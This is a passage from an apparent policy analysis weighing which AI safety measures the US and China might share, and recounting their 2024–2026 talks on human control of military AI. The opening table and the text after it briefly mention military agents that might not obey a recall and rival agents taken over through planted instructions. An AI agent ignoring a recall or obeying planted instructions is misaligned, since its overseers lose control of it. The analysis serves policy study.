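| Warnings that an AI system has malfunctioned | It is less likely to mistake an accident for an attack | Little, beyond news of the failure |
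| Tests of whether agents obey a recall | Fewer enemy agents keep running after a ceasefire | More confidence in sending agents out |
| Automatic limits on where aircraft and ships can go | Fewer collisions and border crossings | Some, though much of this is already public |
| Training that resists planted instructions | Third parties find it harder to take over enemy agents | A lot, because it closes off a way to attack them |
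| Tuned military models and data from operations | Little | A lot |

Tests of whether cyber agents can be recalled are the hardest to judge. Sharing them during a war would help the enemy use its agents more boldly, but a ceasefire could fail if some of those agents did not stop. A country might reasonably withhold the tests during the fighting and offer them when negotiations begin.

Safety talks can also be a way to gather intelligence. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former American officials who said the talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can presumably learn about American weaknesses in the same way, so both sides have reason to decide beforehand what their experts may discuss.

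### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The American and Chinese governments have agreed on principles and channels for talking, but no public agreement commits either to share alignment methods. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". GZERO Media's *China says no to AI powered nukes* describes months of reported Chinese reluctance to enter nuclear arms talks. Disputes unrelated to safety can also end safety talks. In July 2024 China ended separate talks on nuclear risk because of American arms sales to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*.

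Little happened for the next year and a half. China raised AI as an area for cooperation when Xi met President Trump in South Korea in October 2025, but CNAS (2026) reported the following May that no further discussions had followed. In February 2026 the United States and China both declined to sign a declaration on military AI at an international summit in Spain. RealClearWire's *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026) notes that 35 other countries signed it, none of them with comparable computing power.

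Before Trump and Xi met in Beijing that May, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) suggested that they reaffirm the 2024 commitment and discuss how to handle AI errors in a crisis. CNAS wanted experts from both sides to start working on the use of AI in nuclear operations. The leaders agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety, but not specifically to either proposal.

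When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments also set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which was to meet by November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical except that the White House version uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications as well, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

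Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, describes these steps as confidence-building measures, meaning voluntary arrangements that make rivals more transparent to each other. They cannot be enforced or verified and do not limit what either side can build, which may be an advantage. In the model above, sharing methods reduces the number of accidents but leads the rival to field more weapons. A warning channel reduces the harm from each accident, because the other side is less likely to retaliate, and gives the rival little reason to expand its fleet. If warnings halved the harm from the one accident expected each year, the US would avoid more harm than it does by preventing 0.4 accidents, and would face no extra weapons.

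The channel can do this only if both sides use it quickly and believe what they hear. A military may be slow to admit that it has lost control of a system, especially in a crisis, when the admission would reveal a weakness. It could also use a false warning to disguise a deliberate attack. As of mid-November, officials had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

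It is also unclear whether the dialogue met on time. On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying the dialogue had been launched. Six days later, EconoTimes still described the talks as upcoming. Neither government appears to have published results by early December.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the 2024 commitment, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is vaguer. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement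 will work. An officer who launched a thousand drones and let them choose their targets would arguably comply with it, and so would the campaign in Iran, where people approved the strikes.

Washington has meanwhile kept trying to limit China's computing power. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent saw no conflict between competing over AI and agreeing to keep people involved in military decisions. The two policies could even support each other. If the talks ever led to shared control methods that let China run more planning and cyber agents, a shortage of chips would limit how many it could add. The shortage would limit small drones much less, because they don't need the most advanced chips.
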